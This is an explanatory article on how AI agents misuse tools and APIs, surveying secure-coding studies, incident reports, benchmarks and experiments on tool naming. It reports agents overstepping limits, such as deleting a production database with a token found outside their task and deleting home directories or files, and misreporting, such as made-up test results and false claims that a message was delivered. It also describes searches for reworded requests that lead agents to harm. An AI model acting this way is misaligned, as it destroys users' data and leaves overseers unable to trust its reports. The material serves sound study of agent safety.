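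A reminder to be secure can still leave some requirements unstated. Wu and colleagues found that, without a reminder, agents wrote working, secure code in 34% of attempts at memory safety tasks, where the necessary check is part of writing the code well. Agents did so in under 1% of attempts at information exposure tasks, where the program had to withhold data that the description never called private. The reminder barely helped with the information exposure tasks because it didn't tell agents which data to withhold.

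### Defaults with and without Copilot

Developers now often write code with a model, so either could catch the other's mistakes. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks. One was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to get permission to read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, a protocol that lets an app use someone's account without learning the password. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The instructions made clear that security would count.

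Copilot helped developers write working code. On the OAuth task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, taking 23 minutes on average, while 10 of the 22 without it succeeded, taking 62 minutes. But none of the 44 developers produced a fully secure solution to either task, and Copilot did not significantly improve security.

Java's defaults made a large difference on the connection task. By default, Java checks that a trusted authority has issued the server's certificate. Only three developers replaced this check with code that accepts any certificate, two without Copilot and one with it. The interface used in this task did not automatically check that the server's name matched the certificate, and no developer in either group added that check.

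The default was also unusually convenient in this study because the researchers had already set up the machines to trust the test server. In ordinary work, Java often rejects a test server's certificate, which tempts people to switch the check off. The experiment shows that people and Copilot will leave a safe default alone when it causes no trouble, but it didn't test what they do when the default blocks their work.

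Only two developers deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot. The researchers later asked Copilot for a security review in the 38 conversations they still had. Copilot then corrected an unsafe or unspecified protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing name check in 42% of cases, but it never suggested several of the missing OAuth protections.

Current models can also misuse APIs that have unsafe defaults. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks was to import YAML files with the Java library SnakeYAML. Kimi-K3 used the library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file specify which Java classes the program creates, and an attacker can exploit this. The code passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed both sets. The shortest way to call the library was unsafe, as with ECB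 on Android, and some models avoided it, as some developers avoided ECB.

### Calls to functions that don't exist

Java's cryptography library is old and very widely used. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) tested models on Rust, a newer language with a stricter compiler. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder wrote 240 programs that encrypt data with one of two modern ciphers. The models had one attempt at each program and never saw the compiler's error messages. Only 56 programs (23.3%) compiled.

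The researchers attributed 41.3% of the failures to calls to functions that don't exist, but that share may be too high. They list `generate_nonce()` as an invented function, but they told the models to use it in one of their prompts, and a program that calls it compiled. In some of these failures, the models may therefore have called real functions incorrectly.

The researchers flagged 32 of the 56 programs that compiled (57%). That rate is close to Llama's in the Java study, but all 32 programs had the same moderate fault, in that they crash if encryption or decryption fails. Only two contained a critical misuse. One had a key written into the code, and the other encrypted twice with the same nonce, a value that must be new for every message.

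Calling an invented function is in some ways a safer mistake than using ECB mode, because the compiler rejects the program before it can do any harm, much as a schema check rejects a malformed tool call.

Supplying the missing information sometimes solved the problem. When the prompt gave the exact functions for creating keys and nonces, all ten of GPT-4o's programs for one cipher compiled, but none of its programs for the other cipher compiled under any prompt, including the equivalent one. Examples may be more useful than function names. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) gave models documentation for four less common Python libraries. Removing the code examples cut accuracy from 0.66–0.82 to 0.22–0.39, according to a summary in *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026).

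### Does more reasoning help?

The evidence that limited effort causes misuse in models is mixed. *Compared to What?* (2026) examined generated code that configures servers and networks. A setting that made models reason before answering reduced security weaknesses by 13.2% on simple tasks, but telling them to think step by step had no significant effect. The models used a median of 29 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning on these tasks, so the study doesn't show what much longer reasoning would do.

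Wu and colleagues used the highest settings, but even the best agent wrote working, secure code for only a quarter of the tasks. Most of the models took about as many steps to reach secure solutions as insecure ones. In *SecReason* (2026), between 13% and 36% of the working programs that reasoning models wrote for one benchmark failed its security tests, though the models had mentioned security in their reasoning for many of the insecure programs.

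The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than its length. *SecPI* (2026) found that the model QwQ 32B wrote more secure code when its reasoning about security was better. But models can explain a security rule and still not know which function to call. In the Rust study, one prompt made the models answer questions about nonces and keys before writing code. Only 4 of the 60 resulting programs compiled, compared with 21 of 60 after a plain request.

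### From familiar libraries to unfamiliar tools

In most of these experiments, models wrote code for languages and libraries that were common in their training data. The shop's agent was not trained on `refund_payment`, so it has fewer habits, good or bad, for using it, though it may still apply one learned from a tool with a similar name.

Gaps in the description therefore matter more, because the model can't fill them from memory. Even good documentation doesn't fully replace familiarity. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) gave models the documentation, source code or usage examples for private libraries, and generally found that training a model on the library worked better.

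In other respects the agent's job is easier. It doesn't have to search a manual, because the tool's definition is already in its context. It also has far fewer decisions to make than a programmer encrypting data in Java, because `refund_payment` has only two parameters.

The conditions in which Lu and colleagues gave the model passages along with the task are the closest of these experiments to tool use, because the model worked from text in its prompt. But the text was about an API that the model already knew, and most of it warned against mistakes or showed how to avoid them, whereas the definition of `refund_payment` does neither.

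The mistakes also differ. A reminder about security can lead a model to avoid ECB mode, but it would not have given the shop's agent the information that the tool takes amounts in cents.

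## What mistakes do agents make when they call tools?

Evidence about agents' tool calls comes from user reports and benchmarks. In bug reports, forums and blog posts, people describe damage their agents have done. These reports involve real work and real data, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody counts the calls that went well. Benchmarks, which are sets of prepared tasks with known correct outcomes, do provide an error rate, but only for tasks that researchers chose, sometimes because they expected agents to fail.

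### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing the files on a user's computer. Of these, 205 were GitHub bug reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national vulnerability database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They worked out their categories by labelling 100 reports themselves, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

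In 158 of the reports, an agent was confirmed to have caused harm. Another 49 demonstrated a way to cause harm, and 83 described a flaw without showing any harm from it. Agents overwrote files in 44% of the 207 reports of confirmed or demonstrated harm, for example by replacing source code with placeholders. They deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. Some of the 207 were attacks, so these percentages don't describe accidents alone, and leaks probably make up a smaller share of accidents.

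The damage was often permanent. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the data, 23% described a total loss and 17% a partial one. In another 29%, recovery took substantial work, such as restoring a backup. In the remaining 31%, recovery was easy.

Most of the agents did not notice the harm they had done. In the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm in 21%, and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. Of the users, 83% noticed the harm at once. But people can only report harm they notice, and a missing folder is easier to notice than a wrong number in a record. A collection of such reports will therefore contain few mistakes like the fifty-cent one, however common they are.

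The counts also aren't a sound basis for ranking the products. Claude Code appears more than twice as often as Cursor, but the difference could come from the number of users, the tasks they assign, or how readily they file bug reports on GitHub.

### What caused the damage

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports and often found several in the same report. The table lists the causes that concern the model's own mistakes.

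| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Deleted files that the user wanted to archive |
| Wrong scope | 50 | Deleted all the project's code instead of only the files it had created |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Wiped a drive because of faulty quotation marks in a command |
| Ignored an instruction | 38 | Acknowledged a rule, then skipped it while working on the problem |
| Lost an instruction | 28 | Forgot a rule after the harness shortened a long conversation |

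The last cause can occur when a conversation becomes too long for the model's context and the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. If the summary omits the user's rule, the model no longer has it.

Incorrect tool use is the smallest group, but it contains the clearest example of an interface problem. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`. On Linux and macOS, agents usually run commands through a shell, a program that interprets lines of text. A shell treats an unquoted `~` as short for the user's home directory, which normally holds their documents, photos and settings. The agent didn't escape the character (mark it as an ordinary part of a name), so the command deleted the home directory.

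This call was wrong, but it was valid because a shell tool typically has one main parameter, the text of the command, and its schema accepts any text. The rule about `~` was very likely in the model's training data, since many shell tutorials include it, but the agent didn't apply it. Similarly, the models that wrote flawed C code could often spot the flaw afterwards. A separate tool for deleting files, with a parameter that takes a file's name literally, would have deleted the right file without the agent needing to remember the rule.

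Windows junctions can cause a similar mistake. A junction looks like a folder but leads to a folder somewhere else, so a program that empties it may delete files in a place the user never mentioned. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* blames this feature for a large loss in 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports allegations that the agent was Claude Code and that the deletion took 103 seconds.

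The model's behaviour was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness (the software around the model) in 218, and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. The 83 reports of flaws without harm probably raise the harness's total, since someone who finds a flaw before it does damage is usually looking at the harness. Agents also sometimes found other ways to do what a restriction was meant to prevent.

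User review failed in two ways. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the harness asked but gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions. Zhong and colleagues' remedy, a file system called YoloFS, shows the changes a command has made and lets the user undo them.

### A deleted production database

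In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS. Car rental businesses rely on the company's software, according to Tom's Hardware. In an article collected by the AI Incident Database, PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where programmers test changes, when it found that its login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call, which the agent authorized with an API token, a string of characters that works like a password, that it had found elsewhere and that was unrelated to the job.

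The call named the operation, `volumeDelete`, and gave one value, the volume's ID. That ID, a string beginning `3d2c42fb`, doesn't show whether the volume holds test data or a company's live records. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab observes that people know production from staging "even when the API treats them the same".

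Railway already gave people who deleted a volume in its web dashboard 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. This had suited the API's older users, which were mostly scripts that programmers had written in advance. An agent, however, needed the chance to undo a deletion at least as much as dashboard users did.

Railway's API documentation did describe the deletion as permanent, as an employee pointed out in *Postgress volume lost*, a support forum thread about another customer's loss of a volume in the same month. The 48-hour window appeared elsewhere in the documentation and applied only to the dashboard. But the API accepted the call whether or not the caller had read either page.

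The token made matters worse because it gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens that work for a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that the sign-up steps didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Android developers ended up with ECB mode in a similar way, by writing the shortest line of code.

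Crane reported that the volume's backups were gone too. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made them look unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data. Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to deletions through the API, and it now also delays deleting backups.

The model made the mistake of looking for a token and treating deletion as a way to fix a login problem, a wrong goal in Zhong and colleagues' terms. The interface features didn't cause that mistake, but they determined how much damage it did. With a narrower token the call would have failed, and with the 48-hour window somebody could have undone the deletion that afternoon.

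### Five ways to get a parameter wrong

Benchmarks let researchers examine individual calls more closely. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified five types of error that the model ToolLLaMA made when filling in the parameters of web APIs. In their running example, a user wants search suggestions about "Bonds" for Australia, and the tool takes the search text in `q` and a country code in `region`. The table illustrates each type of error with this tool and relates it to the three kinds of faulty call.

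| Type of error | Example | Resulting call |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Leaves out `region` | Malformed if the schema requires it, otherwise valid but wrong |
| Redundant information | Adds a limit on the number of results | Valid but wrong, if the limit hides something the user wanted |
| Invented parameter name | Writes `query` instead of `q` | Malformed |
| Specification mismatch | Writes "Australia" instead of "AU" | Malformed if the schema lists the codes, otherwise usually a failed call |
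| Task deviation | Writes "US" | Valid but wrong |

An error can spread from one call to the next. The user in the example also wants details of the first suggestion, so the agent has to copy an ID from the first tool's result into a second call. If it copies the wrong one, the second call may fail or return details of something else.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers collected 600 runs from each of four models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus. They then altered the tool definitions, the user's requests or the tools' results in 15 ways and compared the new parameters with the original ones. All four models are now old and weak, so the error rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the pattern is still useful.

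Giving a parameter the wrong data type in a tool's definition produced specification mismatches in 21% to 24% of runs, because the models followed the definition even when it was false. No other change to the definitions produced these mismatches in more than 4.5% of runs.

Removing a detail from the user's request made models deviate from the task in 42% to 59% of runs, largely because they made up a value instead. The APIs' responses didn't show that the values were made up. When the first detail was missing, GPT-3.5-Turbo's parameters deviated from the task in 58% of runs, but 97.7% of its API calls still succeeded.

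A damaged tool result could also make a task fail without affecting the parameters much. When the researchers corrupted the format of the tools' results, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on whole tasks fell to 56%, compared with about 85% after milder changes.

The rates for small changes may be too high. GPT-3.5-Turbo deviated in about 19% of runs even when the researchers only switched the field names in the results from one common naming style to another. Such a small change is unlikely to have confused the model that often. Its answers probably varied between runs anyway, and the researchers counted those differences as errors.

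### Unsafe actions in office work

Many benchmarks can't detect a call that is valid but wrong. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, point out that tests of tool calling mostly score whether a call is well formed, so they barely test whether an agent cancels a meeting without asking. For *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built working imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive, gave agents 44 office tasks, and compared the services' databases before and after each run to see what the calls had done.

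Twenty of the tasks measured only whether the agent finished the job. The other 24 were safety tasks, in which the agent could do harm, for example by sending confidential figures outside the company. The six models in the table all ran in the same harness, OpenClaw, with documentation for each service and ten general rules of conduct.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Safety runs with an unsafe action |
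|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% |

The worst result with the same help was 33%, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Google's harness. The range of 7% to 33% covers only runs on safety tasks, which Li and colleagues designed to bring out violations. Some of the tasks contained instructions planted by an imaginary attacker, so the figures include both accidents and attacks.

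The ranking of the models in the last column is unreliable because there were only 24 safety tasks. The plausible range is 8% to 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also scored well partly because it declined 39 runs in response to a warning that authentication was disabled.

Without the documentation or the rules, the same models in OpenClaw completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in at most 4% of the safety runs. Agents without documentation made up commands, which produced more than a thousand harmless error messages. Documentation alone made the agents more capable but also more dangerous, and adding the general rules made them somewhat less dangerous.

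Several of the harmful runs involved no attacker. When asked for a one-time mailbox cleanup, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent filters that would keep sorting future mail. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to lock down sensitive files, also removed public access to a blog draft that its owner had meant to share. In another task, a legal document prohibited amending the contracts until the client had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed this rule in OpenClaw, but every other pairing of model and harness broke it in 15% to 67% of runs.

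In one case, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to send a Slack message and received the error `channel_not_found`. They then sent the message to Slackbot, Slack's automatic assistant, instead. That call succeeded, but the agents wrongly reported that the intended person had received the message. An error message that explained how to find the right recipient might have helped, though the study didn't test one.

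### Looking for requests that go wrong

Harm from an ordinary request may be too rare to show up in a few dozen fixed tasks. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for cases of it (*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*). They studied computer-use agents, which look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard, so the agents' tool interface is mostly designed for people.

The researchers started from 66 harmless tasks in an existing benchmark. For each task, a language model generated a harm that could plausibly occur and reworded the request slightly to make that harm more likely. The new wording still had to sound like a real user, have a safe interpretation, and not ask for the harm. The search began with 361 pairs of a possible harm and a reworded request. If the agent completed the task safely, a model revised the wording and tried again, up to ten times.

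One task was to create a restricted account for SSH, a system for logging in to a computer remotely. After a small change in wording, the agent switched on password logins for the whole machine, which made it easier to attack. An operation that created one restricted account and had no parameter for machine-wide settings would not have given the agent that option.

With GPT-5 revising the requests, the search succeeded against Claude 4.5 Haiku in 72.5% of attempts on operating system tasks and 60.8% on tasks that used several applications. The rates were 81.6% and 67.8% for OpenAI's Operator. For Claude 4.5 Opus, tested on a random sample of 120 starting points, they were 85.0% and 86.7%. Haiku wrote out its reasoning as it worked, while Operator did not. A language model judged the outcomes, and three researchers who checked cases it had marked as harmful agreed with its judgment in 79.5%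 of them.

These figures measure how often a determined search finds a harmful run, so they are far higher than the rate a user would encounter. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. They also counted only harm that the agent worked towards because it had misjudged what the user wanted, which excluded plain mistakes such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save".

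The successful wordings often worked on other models too. Jones and colleagues gave 117 of them, each confirmed by a person, to seven other agents and ran each one three times. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% caused harm at least once. Many of the requests left a limit unstated. For example, a vague request to clean up led agents to delete too much, as it had in the field reports.

### Which errors shrink as models improve?

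Malformed calls have become rarer. Xiong and colleagues ran the same tests on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the newer GPT-4o-mini. Averaged over the 15 alterations, the share of runs with an invented parameter name fell from 0.9% to 0.1%, while task deviation fell only from 28% to 26%. So even among early models, the errors that a schema check can catch were disappearing faster than those it can't.

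This holds only when the model has the tool's definition. The models in ClawsBench were much stronger than GPT-4o-mini and still made up commands when they had no documentation.

In the first half of 2026, there was little sign that stronger models were better at keeping to what the user wanted. In ClawsBench, the model that completed the most tasks also tied for the most unsafe actions. Jones and colleagues also tested Claude 4.6 Opus on the 30 starting points in each group that had led to the worst harm from Haiku. The search still succeeded in 80% of the operating-system cases and 70% of the others, according to the automatic judge.

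Later results from OpenAI are better. *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including unauthorised transactions and data loss. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also gave both models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they were allowed to work on. Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none.

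Anthropic's models have improved less steadily. In the company's behaviour tests, Claude Mythos 5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. For the later Mythos 5.1, it found one class of unwanted actions, all aimed at finishing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 such responses in every ten million, enough to keep producing public reports.

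Small models are still much worse at calling tools, but people use them because they are cheap and run on ordinary computers. Kovalenko and Redchych instructed Qwen3-4B, an open model, to always get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. On the main test, it deleted things or sent messages without confirmation 94 times. Small models also repeated actions such as sending an email. A larger model may do this too when it can't tell whether the first attempt worked.

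Some errors happen because the model lacks information. Zhong and colleagues note that even a better model can't follow an instruction that has dropped out of its context. It also can't tell from `3d2c42fb` that a volume belongs to a live business, just as the shop's agent couldn't tell dollars from cents. Asking the user would help, but none of the small models in Kovalenko and Redchych's tests learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request could have referred to more than one, even after training.

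## How do names and parameter structure change what an agent calls?

The networking library cURL has an option named `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST`, which controls whether it checks that a server's certificate matches the server the programmer meant to reach. The option looks like an on/off switch but takes a number. In 2012, 0 turned the check off, 2 turned it on, and 1 only checked that the certificate contained some name. A neighbouring option, `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER`, was an on/off switch for checking that a trusted authority had issued the certificate.

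Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, found that online payment software from Amazon and PayPal set both certificate-checking options to "true". For the option that checks the website's name, "true" silently became 1, so the software would accept a properly issued certificate for any website, and an attacker on the network could pose as the payment company. The default was 2, so programmers who left the option alone were safe. PayPal introduced this mistake while fixing an earlier version that had switched both checks off.

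cURL's manual explained the values correctly. In a blog post, *libcurl claimed to be dangerous* (2012), the library's maintainer objected that none of its options were true-or-false values and that nobody had complained about this one in over ten years. Less than a month later, though, a new version of cURL rejected the value 1 with an error and left the check on. Since version 7.66.0, according to curl's documentation, 1 has meant the same as 2. The option still has its old name, but the likeliest mistake is now harmless.

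Some designers put a warning in the name itself. React, a library for building web pages, has an option named `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, which inserts raw HTML. HTML supplied by a stranger may contain a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. According to React's *Dangerously Set innerHTML*, the developers meant the name to be frightening. They also made the option accept only an object with a key named `__html`, so nobody can pass it ordinary text by accident. React's *Design Principles* adds that long, distinctive names are easy to search for and that this one is "hard to miss in a code review".

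The cURL name misled programmers about which value to send, and the React name is meant to make them think before using the option at all. Most experiments on agents have instead measured which of several tools a model picks.

### Choosing between equivalent tools

Li and colleagues found 78 sets of parameters for `send_email` in their survey of MCP tools, and they also tested whether such differences affect which tool a model chooses. The five tasks were sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, creating a GitHub issue (such as a bug report) and creating a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to the code). In each trial, a model received a request and two, three or five tools that could all carry it out. The tools differed in only one field, with variations based on real MCP tools.

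The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. All ran with reasoning off except Gemini, which ran at its minimum reasoning setting. Each task had 50 requests, and the researchers rotated the tools so that each appeared equally often in each position. They recorded which tool the model called but never ran the call.

A model might choose a tool because of the field being tested or because the tool came first in the list. To separate these effects, the researchers used a conditional logit model, a formula that gives each tool a weight:

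```
chance of choosing a tool = its weight / total weight of all the tools
weight = e^(β + γ)
```

The coefficient β measures the effect of the version being tested, such as one with a more common parameter name, and is zero for tools that don't use that version. The coefficient γ measures the effect of the tool's position and cancels out if we treat all positions as equal.

Suppose a model is choosing among three tools, one of which has the favoured version, and β is 3.82. That tool has a weight of e^3.82, or about 45.6, and the other two have a weight of 1 each. The model therefore chooses the favoured tool about 96% of the time (45.6 / 47.6). If β were zero, it would choose that tool 33% of the time.

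The 3.82 figure is the median size of the parameter effects that were clearly different from zero. The median for server names was 1.48, which would give the favoured tool 69% of calls. The table shows how often each field had a clear effect when there were three tools.

| Field | Example of the two versions | Clear effects |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | `email-server` or `message-server` | 19 of 29 |
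| Tool name | `send_email` or `send_gmail` | 6 of 29 |
| Description | With or without an explanation of the parameters | 21 of 30 |
| Parameters | `to` and `body`, or `recipient_id` and `message` | 23 of 28 |

Some totals are below 30 because a few models chose too uniformly for the formula to produce an estimate. In both missing parameter cases, the model chose the more common version every time.

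A more misleading tool name might have had a much larger effect than the table shows. The paired tool names were close in meaning, such as `place_order` and `create_order`, whereas some of the parameter changes suggested that the tool needed a different kind of input.

### Parameter names as documentation

A single parameter name can greatly affect how often models choose a tool. Li and colleagues offered models two email tools that were identical except that one had a parameter named `to` and the other named it `recipient_id`. The models chose the `recipient_id` tool in 1% to 10% of trials. When the second tool used `receiver` instead, they chose it in 35% to 51% of trials, closer to the 50% expected by chance.

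The likely reason is that the requests gave an email address, such as kevin@example.com, while `recipient_id` suggests an internal code for a person. When both tools were given the same parameter descriptions, the models chose the `to` version only 50% to 60% of the time, so most of the preference for `to` disappeared. The models had apparently relied on the name because the interface gave no other information about the parameter. The SilentProbe study found that many real interfaces also provide only a parameter's name.

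Models also preferred separate parameters to grouped ones. One version of the issue-creation tool had four parameters (`owner`, `repo`, `title` and `body`), while the other had a single `params_dict` that could contain anything. Given three tools, the five models chose one with separate parameters in 93% to 100% of trials. This was reasonable because the grouped version didn't list the fields it needed. The grouped version of the ordering tool did list its three fields, with the same types, but four of the five models still favoured separate parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had no clear preference.

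Part of this preference came from the wording of the request. One pull-request tool took a GitHub repository's owner and name as two parameters, and the other took them as a single path, such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`. GPT-5.4 mini's coefficient for the two-parameter version was 3.82 when the request gave the owner and name separately, but 1.95 when it gave the path. In the three-tool example, that drop would reduce the favoured tool's share from 96% to 78%. All the other models' coefficients fell too. Qwen3.7-Plus's went from 6.05 to −1.01, so it favoured the single-path version when the request gave the path.

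When two ordering tools differed only in their server names or tool names, all five models tested chose the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials. An agent that keeps using one company's server may simply be choosing the tool that the harness lists first.

Real tools usually differ in several fields at once, so the researchers also varied all four fields together in two-tool email trials. Parameters had the largest effect for four of the five models, while the description had the largest effect for Qwen3.7-Plus. Position mattered less than parameters for the four models with precise estimates.

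In most of these trials, either choice would have been correct. The researchers also tried requests that only one tool could fully satisfy. Only one of the two email tools had an optional `cc` parameter for sending a copy to another person. When the request included sending a copy, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second.

They then renamed that tool's `to` parameter as `recipient_id`. Gemini and Qwen still chose the tool every time, but GPT, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the rest, they called a tool with no parameter for the copy. If the researchers had run those calls, some of the emails might well have gone out without the copy, with no error to alert the model. None of the tools in this test had parameter descriptions, and reasoning was off or minimal, so results may be better with a well-documented tool and a model that reasons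 first.

### Familiar, meaningless and misleading names

Experiments with smaller and older models changed names more drastically. In *RoTBench*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six models 105 requests and corrupted the names of the tools and parameters. GPT-4 chose the right tool 80% of the time with the original names. It scored 84% when some names were reversed or replaced with random letters, but 60% when some tools had swapped names. People scored between 86% and 89% in all these conditions.

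The two sets aren't directly comparable. In half of the cases with random or reversed names, the researchers changed only parameter names. In the other half, they changed only half of the tool names, so the tool the model needed had a new name in roughly a quarter of that set. The 60% is an average over 105 cases with shuffled tool names and 105 with altered parameters. Altered parameters had little effect on the choice of tool. If GPT-4 still scored about 80% on those cases, it scored about 40% on the ones with shuffled names.

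A slightly misspelled name sometimes did more harm than a random one. GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell from 75% to 59% with misspelled names, and to 70% with random or reversed ones. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models' tendency to correct misspellings. When a model corrects a misspelled tool name, the call is malformed because no tool has the corrected name.

Training can also tie a model to particular names. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, tested AgentLM-7B, a small model trained on examples of agents at work. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model uses two tools, `search` and `click`. Renaming them `find` and `press` reduced its average score from 78.9 to 5.5. The researchers then trained the model to act consistently when tool names changed, and it scored 76.0 with the synonyms. When they swapped the original names, so that `search` clicked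 and `click` searched, the model scored zero before and after the extra training.

The same study tested what happens when the familiar name belongs to the worse tool. For a question about the origin of Buddhism, the model could call `religion.get_origin` at $0.210 per call or an equivalent tool, `religion.get_origin_1`, at $0.010. The request asked for the cheaper option, and similar requests asked for the faster of two tools. Qwen2.5-3B, after additional training in tool use, made the right call in only about 30% of cases.

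Replacing all the names with neutral ones such as `function_01` raised the score to 60%, but only when the better tool came before its costlier or slower equivalent. When it came after, the model scored 32%. Without familiar names, the model seems to have relied heavily on position.

A newer small model, Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning switched on, did much better. It made the right call in 83% of these cases, where the familiar name belonged to the worse tool, compared with 84% on the unaltered tasks. The two models also differ in training and in how they received the tools, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

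*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents PA-Tool, a method for preventing mistakes by giving tools names that are familiar to the model. PA-Tool shows a model the tool's description and asks it 32 times for a name. It then picks the suggestion most similar to the others, on the theory that a model repeats names it saw often in training. It renames parameters the same way. A program can translate the new names back when the model makes a call, so the tool's own code stays the same.

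In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B, PA-Tool reduced the number of invented tool names by 80%. The largest gain was on requests that no available tool could satisfy, where Llama3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 43.6% to 60.6%. However, Qwen2.5-3B became slightly worse at choosing several tools for one request.

Two people with software engineering backgrounds also renamed the tools to make them more intuitive. Their names beat the originals in 13 of 16 comparisons, and PA-Tool's names beat theirs in 12, often narrowly. So names that seem clear to a programmer usually help small models too. A tool's designer can also ask the model for suggestions, though the best name may differ between models.

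### Names that contradict the code

The cURL programmers could have found the right value in the manual, but the option's name suggested another. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found a language model making a similar mistake with the code in front of it. They asked Gemma-3-27B, with reasoning off, to explain an animation script that contained this function:

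```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The call `randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma usually said the result was between 2 and 9, as if the first parameter, `max`, were an upper limit. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses to the same prompt. With the parameters renamed `a` and `b`, it made the error in 1 of 30. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it.

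The difference between 26 and 1 is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how often names mislead models in general, because the case was hand-picked. A language model searched responses to tens of thousands of prompts for odd behaviour, then looked for changes to the prompt that would remove it. The case also involved explaining code instead of calling a tool. But an agent normally can't see a tool's code, so it has even less information to check a misleading name against.

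Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, looked for the choice of tool in models' internal activity just before the models wrote a call. For each tool, they averaged this activity over two or three requests that needed that tool. They then subtracted one tool's average from another's and added the difference to the model's activity on a new request. In eight models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to Gemma 3 27B, this switched the call to the intended tool for 56% to 78% of the pairs tested.

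Adding the pattern at the model's last layer did not switch its call between `get_weather` and `get_news`, because a change there affects only the first piece of text the model writes, and both names begin with "get". This is a limit of the technique, so it doesn't show that models confuse such tools in ordinary use.

Calls were more likely to be wrong when the model's activity was about equally close to its average activity for each of two tools. Across three models, a randomly chosen wrong call was more ambiguous by this measure than a randomly chosen correct one 74% to 79% of the time. A company that runs its own model could use the measure to flag doubtful calls before running them, although it would miss some errors and flag some correct calls.

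A schema check may not catch a wrong choice of tool, because a model that has written the wrong name can still complete a call that fits that tool's schema. After the researchers switched the tool, some models went on to write parameters that suited the new one. Supplying the new name directly had a similar effect.

### Which tool, and is the call safe?

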